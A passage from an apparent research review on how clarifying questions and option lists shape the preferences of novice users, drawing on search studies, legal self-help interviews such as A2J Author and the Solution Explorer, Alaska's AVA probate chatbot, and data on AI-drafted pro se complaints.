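One participant's paragraph helps to explain why. The participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People can judge a case more reliably than they can state the rule they use. Similarly, a tenant may say that she wants "to sort things out with the landlord" and only realize that she doesn't want to stay when somebody describes another winter there.

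People sometimes answer even clear questions wrongly. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) reports an online experiment in which people searched for a product by answering a system's questions. They answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and between 66% and 84% found the system helpful, but 12–17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. Tests with simulated users who always answer correctly from their notes make assistants look better than they would with real people.

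### Questions that do harm

Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, studied what happens when a search engine asks badly. They had 89 people look up information, for example about the city of Bellevue in Washington. Two experts and a group of pilot users had sorted the questions by quality:

- A poor question was "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?"
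- A middling one was "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?", with the answers "Yes" and "No, Bellevue in Washington".
- A good one was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", followed by five possibilities that included the right one.

The poor question assumes that the person wants a hospital on the other side of the country. Participants could ignore a question, and they mostly ignored the poor ones, which experts and users had judged almost useless. But they still clicked an answer 76 of the 297 times they saw a poor question, about a quarter of the time, and each click added the chosen answer to the search. They may have been exploring, or hoping that the system knew something they didn't.

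Searchers' average satisfaction was 3.33 out of 5 when they saw no questions, 3.33 when they saw two good questions one after the other, and 2.97 when they saw two poor ones. They described sessions with good questions as helpful more often (65% against 25%). They also found more correct results in those sessions (2.8 against 1.9), but that difference could be due to chance, and the sessions lasted nearly twice as long.

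In a large study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion. Good questions improved both search results and satisfaction, but middling and poor ones both did harm, so people might be better off with no questions at all. The middling question in the Bellevue example does allow the correct answer, but it tests the system's guess before asking the person, like a judge who works through the landlord's petition.

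### Preferences made on the spot

Someone who searches for Bellevue already knows whether they mean the one in Washington, but the tenant may not have decided whether to stay in the apartment. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarizes the classic evidence. People may choose A over B when they compare them directly but give B the higher score when they rate each on a scale. They also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the two figures mean the same thing.

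Stated preferences can also be a poor guide to later choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes a study that compared 60 readers' stated tastes with the texts each reader chose from 100 pairs. The stated tastes were of limited use in modeling the choices. If the tenant tells an assistant that her priority is "a fair outcome", the assistant still has very little information about which settlement she would sign.

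For a novice, the difficulty starts earlier, because she may not know which features she could have a preference about. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product features. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as somebody asks. For others, such as collar style, many people need to see examples. For a few, such as the difference between two unfamiliar fabrics, they need an explanation.

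The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 needed help with at least one feature, but which ones varied from person to person. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after getting an explanation.

By the same distinction, the tenant can say at once how much she could pay this month. She may need to see a firm letter and a conciliatory one before she knows which she prefers. She can't say whether she wants to ask for a rent reduction until somebody explains that a broken heater may entitle her to one. Without that explanation, she has no way to answer a neutral question such as "Do you want to raise the condition of the apartment as a defense?"

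According to *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (2025), earlier researchers argued that people who know little about a product struggle with questions about its features, and proposed asking what they will use it for instead. An assistant could ask the tenant, "What do you need this letter to do?" In a preliminary study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants chose the system replies they preferred at different points in a conversation. They mostly preferred questions about features early on and specific items later, once their preferences were firmer.

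Early choices may matter most, because choosing makes a preference firmer. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of an expectant father shopping for his first stroller. He notices that strollers differ in weight, learns from this that weight matters, and may conclude that a heavy stroller is more stable. In their experiments, choosing made people's preferences more stable, and so did choosing repeatedly. If the tenant's first choice comes from a list that somebody else wrote, she may later defend it as her own.

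### Do people take over the options they see?

Saracay and colleagues counted any preference that a participant wrote down after the examples as a success, and did not measure steering. Someone who looks at several necklines and names one may have discovered her taste, or she may have picked the most attractive picture. Their simulations can't distinguish the two either, because each simulated shopper starts with a particular product in mind.

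A controlled experiment with a digital shopping agent offers more direct evidence. Including a feature among those the agent dealt with led people to give it more weight in their purchases, even though nobody argued that it was important. The effect could persist when they later shopped without the agent. An assistant that asks each tenant about the tone of her letter may similarly teach her that tone matters, and she may never think about court deadlines.

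Pictures can have the same effect. Sayres and colleagues mention research on apps that help people identify a skin problem from a photo. The apps made people better at naming conditions, but people also tended to anchor on the example images the apps showed. An app can therefore lead someone to the right or wrong name for a rash, and they may feel they recognize the condition either way.

Changing only the question can shift the preferences people express, but not reliably. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated vehicle that collects coins on its way to a goal. One clip may earn more points while the other contains better driving decisions, so a viewer can reasonably prefer either. The researchers tried to get people to judge by one standard or the other. Rewording the question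 had a significant effect in only some settings. Training people, or showing them the relevant numbers, brought their answers much closer to the chosen standard.

These researchers wanted to change how people applied their values without changing the values themselves. Similarly, "Which plan costs you less?" and "Which plan would you rather live with?" can bring out different answers from a tenant whose values stay the same. The danger is that an assistant records the answer to one question as an answer to the other.

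Of the researchers here, only Li and colleagues looked for steering by a language model's questions, and they found none. After the questions, participants' judgments on the new cases were much like those of people who had written a paragraph without contact with the model. This is reassuring, but the subjects were familiar ones, such as reading tastes, and the questions lasted five minutes and were not designed to push anybody. With 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, a shift of ten percentage points on a single case could easily be mistaken for noise. Comparing group averages would also miss opposite shifts that cancel out.

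The smart-lock trial cannot fill the gap either, because every participant who got a particular question saw the same two options. Requests for a different option fell, which could be a result of good elicitation, but steering would have the same effect if people stopped wanting anything that the question had not mentioned.

None of these studies compared how readily novices and experts adopt the options a system offers. It is reasonable to expect novices to do so more readily, because they have fewer preferences to compare with a list and can't tell what is missing from it. But an expert may also accept a familiar category too quickly, and a novice who knows she is one may ask for help before choosing. Every participant in Saracay and colleagues' study asked for examples or an explanation at least once.

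### Naming a problem or replacing an aim

An assistant's influence on users can be good for them. Saracay and colleagues argue that a helpful assistant should bring up things the user has never heard of, such as the fact that hiking boots come in different widths, before she makes a bad purchase. A user who learns this and starts to care about width has changed her preferences, and would probably thank the assistant. Without that influence, she would have bought boots that hurt.

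The tenant might say, "I can't pay full rent for a place I can't heat." If the assistant tells her that courts in many states can reduce the rent for a serious defect, it gives her a legal name for something she already wants and adds an option without taking one away. If it then asks "How much of a reduction do you want to claim?", it assumes that she wants to stay and argue over money, when she may have been about to say that she would rather leave with her deposit.

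Helping her express her aim and choosing it for her can look the same in a transcript, because either way she ends up using the assistant's words. A better test is whether she still wants the reduction after hearing what leaving, negotiating and defending the case would each involve. If she does, the assistant has helped her express her aim; if she doesn't, its question probably led her to that choice. An assistant can build this test into the conversation by asking what she would like to happen before it mentions any remedy, and by adding "I don't know yet" to any list it offers.

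The assistant still influences her. Its explanation of three alternatives will emphasize some consequences over others, and she may regard it as an authority even when it asks an open question. But she can reject any option she is shown, and she wouldn't notice if one were left out.

### The comparison these trials leave out

None of the trials described here compares open questions with lists of options for novices who have a real problem. Li and colleagues came closest, with open and yes-or-no questions, but most of their participants were talking about their own tastes. A trial that filled the gap could recruit people who have just received an eviction notice, through a legal aid service that would give every one of them a lawyer's advice before any deadline. It would assign them at random to one of three versions of an assistant:

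1. The assistant asks, "What has happened, and what would you like to happen?"
2. It offers four aims, such as staying, leaving with the deposit, getting more time and paying less rent, plus "something else" and "I don't know yet".
3. It offers the same list with one of the four aims missing, and the missing aim varies from person to person.

The trial could not start by asking tenants what they want, because that would be an open question and would spoil the comparison. But with random assignment, the three groups should begin with similar aims on average. A lawyer who doesn't know which version a tenant used would then interview her, go through all the alternatives, and record the relevant facts and her final choice.

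Counting how many of those facts are missing from the assistant's notes would show which kind of question brings out more of what people know. The third group would show the effect of steering. If 30% of tenants choose to leave when the list includes leaving, and only 20% type it in under "something else" when it doesn't, the list has changed the answer of one tenant in ten. Detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 290 people per group for each aim left off the list, far more than most of these trials had. The lawyer's interview would then show how many of those tenants go back to wanting to leave once somebody mentions it, and how many now prefer an option from the list.

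The trial could include tenants who have been through an eviction case before, to test whether novices are easier to steer. Some participants should also get a question with a false premise, such as "When did the landlord refuse the repair?", followed by a correction from the lawyer. The memory experiments suggest that some of them would come to believe the landlord had refused. In this trial, unlike in the film studies, the landlord's records could sometimes show whether the refusal happened.

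## Question-asking software used by people without lawyers

People with real legal problems have been answering questions from software since at least 2005. The older programs ask fixed questions that lawyers or court staff wrote in advance, while some newer ones use a language model that writes its questions during the conversation. The programs' operators can count how many people start and sometimes how many finish, but they know much less about whether the questions suited each person's problem.

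### Interviews that fill in a form

People without lawyers have repeatedly named complicated court forms as a major source of confusion, according to *Court Form Accessibility* (Salyzyn, Burkell and colleagues, 2025). A guided interview presents questions on a screen, one step at a time, and fills in the form with the answers. Many American interviews run on A2J Author, a tool from the nonprofit CALI. Legal aid lawyers, court staff and law students write the interviews, according to CALI's *A2J Author*. The interviews cover matters such as divorce, protection orders, child support and debt collection suits.

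Suppose the tenant with the broken heater uses an interview program for people answering an eviction case. It might ask for the date on the court papers, whether she agrees that she owes the rent, and whether anything in the apartment needed repair. She ticks "heating", and the program prints a finished answer that includes a repair defense. She doesn't need to know that the heater matters to her case, because the program asks every tenant about repairs.

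But she has to pick the right interview first, and CALI's *The Software* reports more than 1,000 in active use. The menu is itself a closed question, and no one is there to notice a wrong answer. She is looking for help with a letter, and if she chooses an interview that writes repair requests, every question will make sense to her while her court deadline passes.

In *Creating New Pathways to Justice* (2015), Thompson, a lawyer for the British Columbia government, objects that many online interviews mainly steer people into court procedures, when they may need help settling their dispute.

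It is hard to tell how many people give up partway. CALI counts more than seven million uses of its interviews since 2005. Elsewhere it says that A2J Author has helped more than four million people generate more than 2.6 million documents. Taken literally, these figures mean that about a third of those people left without a document, though CALI may be counting visits as people. Some may also have stopped for a good reason, such as learning that they had the wrong form.

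Figures for Guide & File, a similar service in California's courts, have the same weakness. According to the *2022 Guide & File Report* (2022), more than 160,000 people visited the site in 2020, and completed interviews rose by 150% from the year before. A rise was likely because the courts were urging people to stay away during the pandemic. The growth rate also doesn't show what share of visitors finished an interview.

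### One seller's path through the Solution Explorer

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims of up to $5,000, condominium disputes and several other kinds of cases online. Before filing a claim, people must use its Solution Explorer, a free program that asks questions and offers legal information. According to the tribunal's *About the CRT*, software and user-experience experts built it with input from legal advocates. The program follows a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question, and uses no language model.

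A writer for The Legal Education Foundation tried the program with Thompson, pretending to be a seller who hadn't been paid. The program asked, "what's the issue with what you sold?" and offered five options. The writer picked "there's a problem with payments or money", then "The buyer hasn't paid", and got two pages on why buyers don't pay and what a seller can do about it. The program then asked whether the buyer had started bankruptcy proceedings, whether the sale was of goods or services, and whether the contract let the seller take the goods back. Finally, the writer could demand the full amount, invite the buyer to negotiate, or drop the matter. The writer chose the first, and the program drafted a polite but firm letter.

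These questions suit a seller whose buyer simply won't pay. But none of them asks what happened, so a seller whose buyer is withholding money over a faulty product could give the same answers and get the same letter. The program includes a warning that a seller may owe a refund if the goods fell apart, but the seller has to recognize that it applies.

The bankruptcy question was the weakest. A seller is unlikely to know the answer, and might even think that the buyer was trying to make the seller bankrupt. The design limited the damage, because "no" and "I'm not sure" led to the same information sheet. Thompson accepted that the question's wording could be clearer. He also promised to look again at the heading "issues" above the summary of the claim, which some users might take to mean that they had made a mistake.

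If the letter doesn't work, the seller can file a claim, and the program copies the earlier answers into the application. The seller can change them, but many people will leave text that is already there. Tribunal staff first look at the case after the seller files. By then the program has sorted the dispute into its categories, and the seller has never described it from scratch.

### A problem that is not on the list

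Thompson's 2015 article describes a concept for a system of this kind and follows a student who can't repay a payday loan. The program asks what type of dispute she has and offers five types, including a purchase, a loan or debt, and an injury. The last option is "My problem is not listed here".

If she chooses it, the program explains the question and asks it again, in case she misunderstood. After that it can invite her to describe her situation in her own words and send the description to the staff. If the program lacks a path for her problem, they can add one. This is better than the "Other" box in most online forms, because the staff notice the missing option and the next person may benefit. However, the student may have to wait for somebody to read her message.

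The safeguard works only for people who can tell that nothing on the list fits. Later the program asks the student what she can say about the debt, and she picks "It's my debt. I'm not disputing that". The next questions are about debt collectors and whether she can pay. If the lender had charged her an illegal fee, she would have needed the option "It's my debt, but I'm disputing something about it", but she would choose it only if she already knew the fee was illegal. The tenant would have the same trouble with "I owe the rent".

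Thompson cites a remedy from other writers, which is to ask people about facts they know and have the program work out the legal category. Few parents could answer "Is your case handled by a Title IV-D agency?", which refers to a federal child support program. The program could instead ask whether the parent has been to a particular street address, perhaps with a picture of the building. Likewise, a program could ask the student what the lender charged her and compare the amount with the legal limit.

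Thompson had a reason to prefer fixed answers, because software of that time couldn't reliably interpret a story in ordinary language. Breaking a problem into small questions made that unnecessary. Language models have removed much of the difficulty, so a program could now ask people to describe the problem in their own words first, then use the fixed questions to check the description.

### Where the other three-quarters went

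In the year to March 2025, people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times, and a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* takes this as a sign that many people settled their disputes themselves. Some surely did, since the letters and negotiation tips are meant to help with that. But others may have given up, found that the tribunal doesn't handle their kind of problem, or opened the program twice. The tribunal's count of uses doesn't distinguish these cases from settlements.

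*Civil Revolution*, a 2021 article in the *Windsor Yearbook of Access to Justice*, reports an independent 2019 survey of 49 people who had used the tribunal. Of these, 37 said the Solution Explorer had given them at least some of the help they needed, and 12 said it had given them none. The most common complaints were that the information didn't help with their problem (43%) and that the program didn't cover it (27%).

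Those percentages can't be generalized to all users. The respondents were volunteers, and more than half had a condominium dispute, partly because the researchers advertised in a Facebook group for owners in conflict with their building councils. More important, only two respondents had used the Solution Explorer without going on to a formal dispute, so the survey doesn't show what happened to the three-quarters of users who stopped there.

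The study does suggest that having someone else present helps. Of the 20 people who had somebody with them, 16 said the program gave them most or all of the help they needed, compared with 5 of the 29 who used it alone. A friend or adviser helped as much as a lawyer. People with helpers may also differ in other ways, but a second person can point out that a question doesn't fit the user's situation, which the program can't do.

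One applicant reported never having heard of the Solution Explorer before the survey, although every applicant has to go through it. People who don't remember answering a program's questions can hardly say how the questions influenced them.

### Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's courts spent more than a year building the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot that answers questions about probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. They released it in January 2026. The court system's legal team drew the approved questions and answers from its own legal documents. The company LawDroid built the software, and a language model writes the replies.

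Suppose a woman whose mother has died asks AVA, "Do I need to go to court?" According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, AVA responds by asking for details such as the type of probate, the value of the estate and the documents required. AVA starts from her question and narrows it down, whereas a fixed interview would have made her choose a form first. But the follow-up questions help only if she can answer them. She can probably estimate the value of the estate, but she is unlikely to know the type of probate, which is close to what she came to find out.

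The court's own instructions may also discourage users from answering questions. On its page *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the Alaska Court System tells users not to give AVA any personal, private or financial information. The instruction is meant to cover things like bank details, but a careful user might well refuse to state the value of the estate.

The team tested AVA by writing 91 questions that users might ask, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car, then recording and judging each reply, as Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) describes. Checking all 91 took too long, so the team cut the list to about 15, a mix of questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions and basic ones.

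This kind of test measures answers to complete questions, not whether AVA asks for a missing fact when the user's first message leaves one out. Thomson Reuters reports 99% accuracy in legal conversations for another legal chatbot, but that figure comes from the chatbot's developers and doesn't show whether it asks for missing facts either.

NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) describes problems in AVA's development. One version advised people who needed legal help to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Early versions also offered so much sympathy that grieving testers got annoyed, so the team removed the condolences. Stacey Marz, the administrative director of the courts, had wanted AVA to match the staff who help people by phone. She told NBC News that the team gave up this goal because some answers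 were inaccurate or incomplete.

AVA covers only estates in Alaska, which makes its errors easier to find but limits the help it can give. If a woman writes that her late mother's landlord is demanding back rent, AVA can help with the probate part of her problem but not the housing part.

### Questions that decide who gets a lawyer

Legal aid offices question people to decide whether to take their cases. *Getting in the Door* (2024), a study done with help from four legal aid organizations in Missouri, examines whether language models can do some of this work. An earlier system, GetAid, relied on hand-built decision trees. In the 2024 study, the model reads the office's intake rules as written, compares them with the applicant's story, and asks about whatever is missing. The researchers set out to measure how accurately models apply the rules, how their mistakes compare with those of human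 staff, and how good their follow-up questions are.

In this setup the office's rules determine what the model asks. If the tenant writes that her landlord is putting her out and her heater is broken, the model might ask for her county, her income and whether she has court papers, because the rules depend on those facts. It has no reason to ask whom she told about the heater. That omission does little harm if she then speaks to a lawyer, who can ask, but a lot if the model wrongly turns her away, because nobody hears the rest of her account. An intake tool should therefore send doubtful cases to a person, even if staff then read some applications that they end up refusing.

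### General assistants in real use

A tenant may skip all these tools and open an ordinary chatbot. The most direct evidence on how often chatbots ask questions is still Zhang, Bao and colleagues' finding that they seldom ask real users for missing details. Benchmark results vary too much to give a more precise estimate. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), the average score for asking clarifying questions was 24%, but four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81%.

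Researchers could count questions in real conversations on a larger scale. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of people who seek advice from language models, cites two public collections with about a million conversations each. Counting question marks would be easy, but deciding which requests needed a question would be hard, because a vague request for a birthday poem may not need one.

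### Complaints that read like a chatbot's work

The effects of these conversations have begun to appear in court files. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share filed by people without lawyers was nearly flat before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose by about three percentage points a year. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found the largest increases in suits that require the most drafting, which chatbots make easier.

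Cohen-Sasson also used a computer to score the complaints, the documents that open these cases, on three features of AI writing: sentences of similar length, certain telltale words and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before 2022 also score high, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts that baseline and estimates that 13.9% of the later complaints written without a court form show signs of AI drafting. The sample covers civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under other federal statutes.

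| Complaints written without a court form, after ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 48% | 39% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61% | 54% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be due to chance. The other differences are less likely to be, but many recent cases are still open. The flag for AI use also misses some users and wrongly marks some people who write in a similar style without AI.

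Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may add citations without improving the underlying case. They may also bring in people with weaker claims who would not have sued before, which would fit the larger share of first-time plaintiffs. A third possibility is that chatbots draft complaints without asking what happened, and fill them with law because they have few facts to work with. The court files aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because they contain the complaint but not the conversation with the chatbot.

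Canadian evidence is more anecdotal. Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025) identifies invented precedents as the best-known problem, but notes that some people have also used chatbots to present or analyze evidence, without success. One example is *Yang v. Gibbs*, a Civil Resolution Tribunal case concerning a fencing company. The tribunal's fixed questions evidently don't stop a party from introducing chatbot output later in the case.

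### From the first message to the filed claim

None of this work traces a particular claim to a particular question. The Solution Explorer comes closest because it visibly carries answers into the application, but nobody has compared those applications with what the same people would have written on a blank page.

Court forms offer a partial comparison. Cohen-Sasson found that signs of AI drafting rose by 4.3 percentage points in complaints on standard court forms, compared with 13.9 points in other complaints. A form that asks for names, dates and events leaves less room for a chatbot's prose. As Cohen-Sasson points out, the form's printed wording could also hide signs of AI drafting. A plaintiff may still have asked a chatbot which facts to include.

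Large counts like these can show that the wording of complaints has changed across thousands of cases, but not what a plaintiff would have said unprompted, or whether the chatbot suggested the claim or only reworded it. If a person would not have sued without the chatbot, there is no other version of the complaint to compare.

Chatbots preserve the user's first message, written before any question, which guided interviews lose. Alaska's courts keep transcripts of AVA's conversations and may let outside organizations audit its answers. An auditor could also compare what people wrote first with what they said after AVA's questions and, with their permission, with the papers they filed. If a fact appears only after a question, the question may have helped the person remember it or may have suggested it. The auditor can tell which if the fact is documented, for example in a car title or a bank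 statement.

Operators of guided interviews could get the same record by putting an empty text box labeled "What happened?" before the first menu. Some people would leave it blank, and others would paste in a paragraph that a chatbot had written for them.
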